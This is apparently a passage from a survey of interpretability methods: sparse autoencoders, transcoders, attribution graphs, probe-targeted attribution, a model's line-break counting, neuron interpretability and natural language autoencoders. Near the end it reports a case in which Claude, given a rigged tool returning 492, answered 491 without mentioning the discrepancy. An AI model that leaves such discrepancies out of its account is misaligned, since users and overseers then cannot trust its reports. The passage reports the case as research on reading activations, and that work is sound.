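They also predicted a mistake that the training rewards would not suggest. According to their account, the network tends to follow whichever route connects a box to a target first and does not compare the lengths of possible routes, even though the agent loses 0.1 points with each step. Shorter routes usually connect sooner, so the agent normally takes them. The researchers made the agent take the longer of two routes by interfering with which one connected first.

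## Tracing the computation behind a concept direction

Taufeeque and colleagues could trace the Sokoban network's plans back to its weights because many of its channels were directly interpretable. In a language model, a concept direction spans thousands of activations, and a single activation in the residual stream seldom means much by itself. To explain how the model computes the value a probe reads, researchers first need smaller units for describing the computation.

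### Sparse autoencoders

The usual source of such units is a sparse autoencoder, like the one that Tiwari and colleagues used to take a truth direction apart. It computes feature strengths *z* from the activations *h* at one layer, then rebuilds the activations from them:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training chooses the feature directions *d*ᵢ and the weights *E*, *c* and *b* to minimise

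|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second keeps most strengths at zero. Training requires no labeled examples. Researchers decide afterwards what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. There are usually several times as many features as activations, because networks are thought to store more concepts than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

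The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are clearly present, so some versions instead keep only the *k* largest strengths, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. Other problems remain. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A linear probe for the same concept can reveal this because it responds where the feature doesn't. Retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed also often recovers fewer than half of the features.

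### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point, so like a probe it leaves out how they came about. A transcoder uses nearly the same equations to describe a step. It predicts an MLP's output *m* from its input *x*:

*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *c*)

*m* ≈ *b* + Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer, so a persistent signal does not need a new feature at each layer.

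With transcoders in place of the MLPs, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges measure how much each feature adds to a later one. If feature *j* reads the residual stream along the direction *e*ⱼ, the edge from feature *i* is

*z*ᵢ (*e*ⱼ · *J d*ᵢ)

where the matrix *J* describes how a small change passes through the layers in between. (For a cross-layer transcoder, this becomes a sum over the layers that feature *i* writes to.) The graph ends in a number that the researcher wants to explain, usually the model's score for its next token.

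A graph of this kind explains a replacement model. To make that model match the original on the prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling at their original values, and add an error term at each layer for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Without these steps the match is much poorer. Barez and colleagues cite an 18-layer model whose full replacement gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of the prompts. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show information moving from one token to another, but not why the attention head moved it. Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computing to train. A set for Gemma-2-9B took about 3,844 hours on high-end graphics processors.

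### Taking the probe score as the target

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) presents Concept-Targeted Attribution, which uses the same kind of graph to explain a probe's score *w* · *h* instead of a token's score. When no layers lie between feature *i* and the probe, the feature contributes *z*ᵢ(*w* · *d*ᵢ) to the probe's score.

Suppose a hypothetical model has two activations, a probe with *w* = (2,1), and a token whose score is *u* · *h* with *u* = (−1,2). Three features are active:

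| Feature | Strength | Direction | Adds to probe score | Adds to token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (2,1) | 15 | 0 |
| B | 2 | (0,1) | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | (−1,2) | 0 | 5 |

The probe score is 17 and the token score is 9. A graph that ends at the token score leaves out A, although A is the main contributor to the probe score.

Palit and colleagues used difference-of-means probes and drew both graphs for prompts about toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They traced each score at the layer where it rises most steeply for positive examples, since a later layer may only carry the information along. Using 50 prompts per concept, they then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score and, in brackets, the share of next tokens that changed.

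| Model and concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
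| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score by 60% without changing any next tokens. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing them lowered the score by less than a third and still changed a quarter of the tokens. Most of the truthfulness score depended on shared features. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate at the chosen layer and had about 11 probe-only features, so there was little to trace. The other Llama results are uneven. Removing the probe-only features for sentiment moved the score from slightly negative to strongly positive, and removing the shared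 features for toxicity raised the toxicity score.

Part of the separation follows from how the features were selected. In the small example, removing A cannot change the token score, because A's direction is perpendicular to *u*. The ablations were still worth running, because a real model can respond indirectly in ways that the graph leaves out. Their results mostly confirmed the graphs. A useful control would be to remove the same number of active features at random. The token-only set for toxicity in Gemma had about 347 features, and removing any 347 active features might change the next token.

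Palit and colleagues conclude that a model's internal belief and its output come from separable computations. Their toxicity results for Gemma show that a probe's reading can depend heavily on features with no visible effect on the next token. Similarly, in the earlier ablation of a truth direction, probe-only features mattered less than shared ones. But the next token is a narrow measure of behaviour, and the model may use the information several sentences later. The shared features also affected both the probe's reading and the next token, so the toxicity direction as a whole does have some effect on the output.

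### What the traced features respond to

The graphs are more informative about what the probes detect. For toxicity, two features in the earliest layer explain much of the score. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and sanity, the other to expletives and slurs. When either is active, the predicted probe score shifts by more than 17 points. So the probe seems to react mainly to abusive words, and less to hostility itself. This is unsurprising, because the training data pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites that keep the topic but remove the offensive words.

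One of the most useful features for truthfulness responds to place names, and many of the training statements were about cities, so the probe may rely partly on its dataset. But the feature labels are uncertain. Palit and colleagues describe another truthfulness feature in one place as responding to factual claims in the style of news reports, and in another as responding to city names.

Sentiment was harder to trace. The presence or absence of features explained only 8% of the variation in the score at the probe's best layer. The most informative feature occurred in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally strong in positive and negative reviews, so it probably marks the text as a film review. The features' strengths, which this analysis ignored, may explain the rest of the variation.

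Palit and colleagues also predicted a probe's accuracy at each layer from the shape of its graphs, using 35 measures such as how densely the features are connected. In Gemma, the predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91. Neighbouring layers have very similar graphs, so the correlation may be high because the predictor was trained on graphs nearly identical to those it was tested on. The prediction also worked in Gemma when the researchers held out all the sentiment or all the reasoning data, which is evidence against this explanation, but it transferred poorly between concepts in Llama. They suggest the method as an indicator that needs no probe, but each graph ends in a probe's direction, so building the graphs still required one.

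### How a model decides to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) went further and connected quantities that can be read from a model's activations to the operations the model performs on them. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of limited width. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn to count characters.

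A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985. However, the model uses more than one direction to store the count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Removing this six-dimensional space hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations for one count with those for another changed whether the model broke the line.

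The extra dimensions make it possible to compare the count with the line width. Put the count *n* and the width *k* on a circle, as (cos *an*, sin *an*) and (cos *ak*, sin *ak*). If an attention head rotates the count by *r* characters before taking the dot product, the result is

cos(*a*(*n* + *r* − *k*))

which is largest when exactly *r* characters remain. If the model stored both numbers along a line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the limit. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this. Several such heads use different offsets. The first of them could not tell 5 remaining characters from 17, but the heads' combined output distinguishes all the values that matter.

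In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular spaces. This allows a flat boundary to separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A classifier using such a boundary predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91.

The researchers also traced how the model computes the character count. Attention heads in the first layer attend to the last line break. Each head roughly estimates the number of characters since then by counting about four per token, and adjusts the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Together, five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

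This account led to a prediction that would not have come from any probe score. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model became much less likely to break the line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were largely code symbols.

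Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching but made little progress. They had not separated the count from the line width, did not expect the model to store the width only at line breaks, and were looking for single directions. They learned what to look for from features found with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, though dozens of these features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on artificial text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, similarly finds that automatic labels often fail to describe the features' role in counting.

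The curve can also exist before it has much effect on the model's output. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines. Removing the subspace that represents the count has no effect early in training, but does more damage as the curve takes shape.

Character counts are a favourable case because, unlike truth and deception, they have a natural order and a program can label them. Even so, the study does not explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

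### Probes built from a formula

A different way to explain a probe is to derive it from a theory of how the network stores information. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from the problem that a plain sum of concept vectors cannot represent order. The sum for 2, 1, 7 is the same as for 2, 7, 1. Their theory gives each item a vector *f*ᵢ and each position a vector *r*ᵢ, and combines them as

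*M* = Σ *f*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵀ

The activations are then a linear function of *M*. To read position *j*, one multiplies *M* by a vector *u*ⱼ chosen so that *r*ⱼ · *u*ⱼ = 1 and its dot product with every other position vector is 0. The other terms are then 0, so *Mu*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ. A linear probe can do this because the operation is linear.

They fitted the formula to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. It explained 94% of the variation in the activations, and when they replaced the real activations with its output, the networks answered correctly 99.97% of the time. They also tried it on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using subject, verb and object as the positions. It explained more than 90% of the variation in models designed to represent sentences, but for three ordinary language models they report only that it exceeded 60%. Probes built from the fitted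 formula performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

This explains why those probes succeed, which an accuracy score alone does not. The constructed probes still depend on labelled data because the researchers specified the items and positions by hand when fitting the formula. All the inputs also had a fixed structure. The formula describes how the network stores the information, but not how the network assembles it from the input.

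### Several correct circuits

Even a traced circuit that passes every test may be one of many that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough for them to list and test all the possible explanations.

They found many subnetworks that each computed the answer perfectly on their own. For any one subnetwork, several interpretations of its units as logic gates fitted their activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching units. Each algorithm matched units in several places and passed the swapping tests perfectly there. These incompatible accounts all describe one trained network, whereas A and B were two separate networks.

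A complete search like this is impossible in a language model, so nobody knows how many rival circuits a typical attribution graph has. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers can settle for any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets them control it. Those who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that have to agree.

Palit and colleagues report some stability across prompts. Their graphs differed, but the features that best predicted the probe score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is limited evidence of stability, because a feature that rarely appears could hardly be a good predictor. It also concerns variation between prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations for the same inputs.

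### Neurons or features

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders and transcoders assume that a network's own neurons are the wrong units to study. The classic evidence was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons, so researchers have to use a second network to separate them.

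In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and now calls that reading a mistake. In InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early work, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of one for each type, but did not mix unrelated things.

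Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The apparent mixtures mostly arise because a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

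The essay is explicitly a working hypothesis, and its percentages come from preliminary audits. As Cammarata acknowledges, the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If one job can extend from "iy" to "do it yourself", a rater can probably find a chain of associations for many neurons that really are mixed. A stricter test would use a neuron's description to predict which new texts activate it.

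Neurons have a clear advantage in being part of the network itself. Using them involves no reconstruction error, and they don't change when someone retrains an autoencoder. The Sokoban channels show how far an analysis can get with such units. Defenders of superposition can reply that a concept may still be spread over many neurons, even if each one is interpretable. Most concept probes also work on the residual stream, which sums the outputs of many components, so interpretable MLP neurons do not make its individual coordinates interpretable. In the line-break study, the count was represented as a curve through six dimensions, built largely by attention heads. The survey by Barez and colleagues, published in November 2026, still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

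### Descriptions in plain language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the choice of unit by having a language model describe the activations in words. One copy of the model receives an activation vector and writes a short text about it. A second copy reads only the text and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training minimises the average of

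|*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))|²

where *V* writes the description and *R* turns it back into activations. The descriptions preserve 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Unlike a probe, this method can find something nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions repeatedly said that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

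Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. When Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made related edits. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur over several tokens. The describing model may also infer things that the activations don't contain, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so the method is far too slow to monitor every token a model generates.

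Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method shows what an activation encodes at one point but gives no insight into the algorithm behind it. The method can still suggest what that algorithm might be. In one test, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool rigged to return 492, but it reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The method's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that answer. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while Claude read the problem and that they influenced its answer more than the tool's result did.
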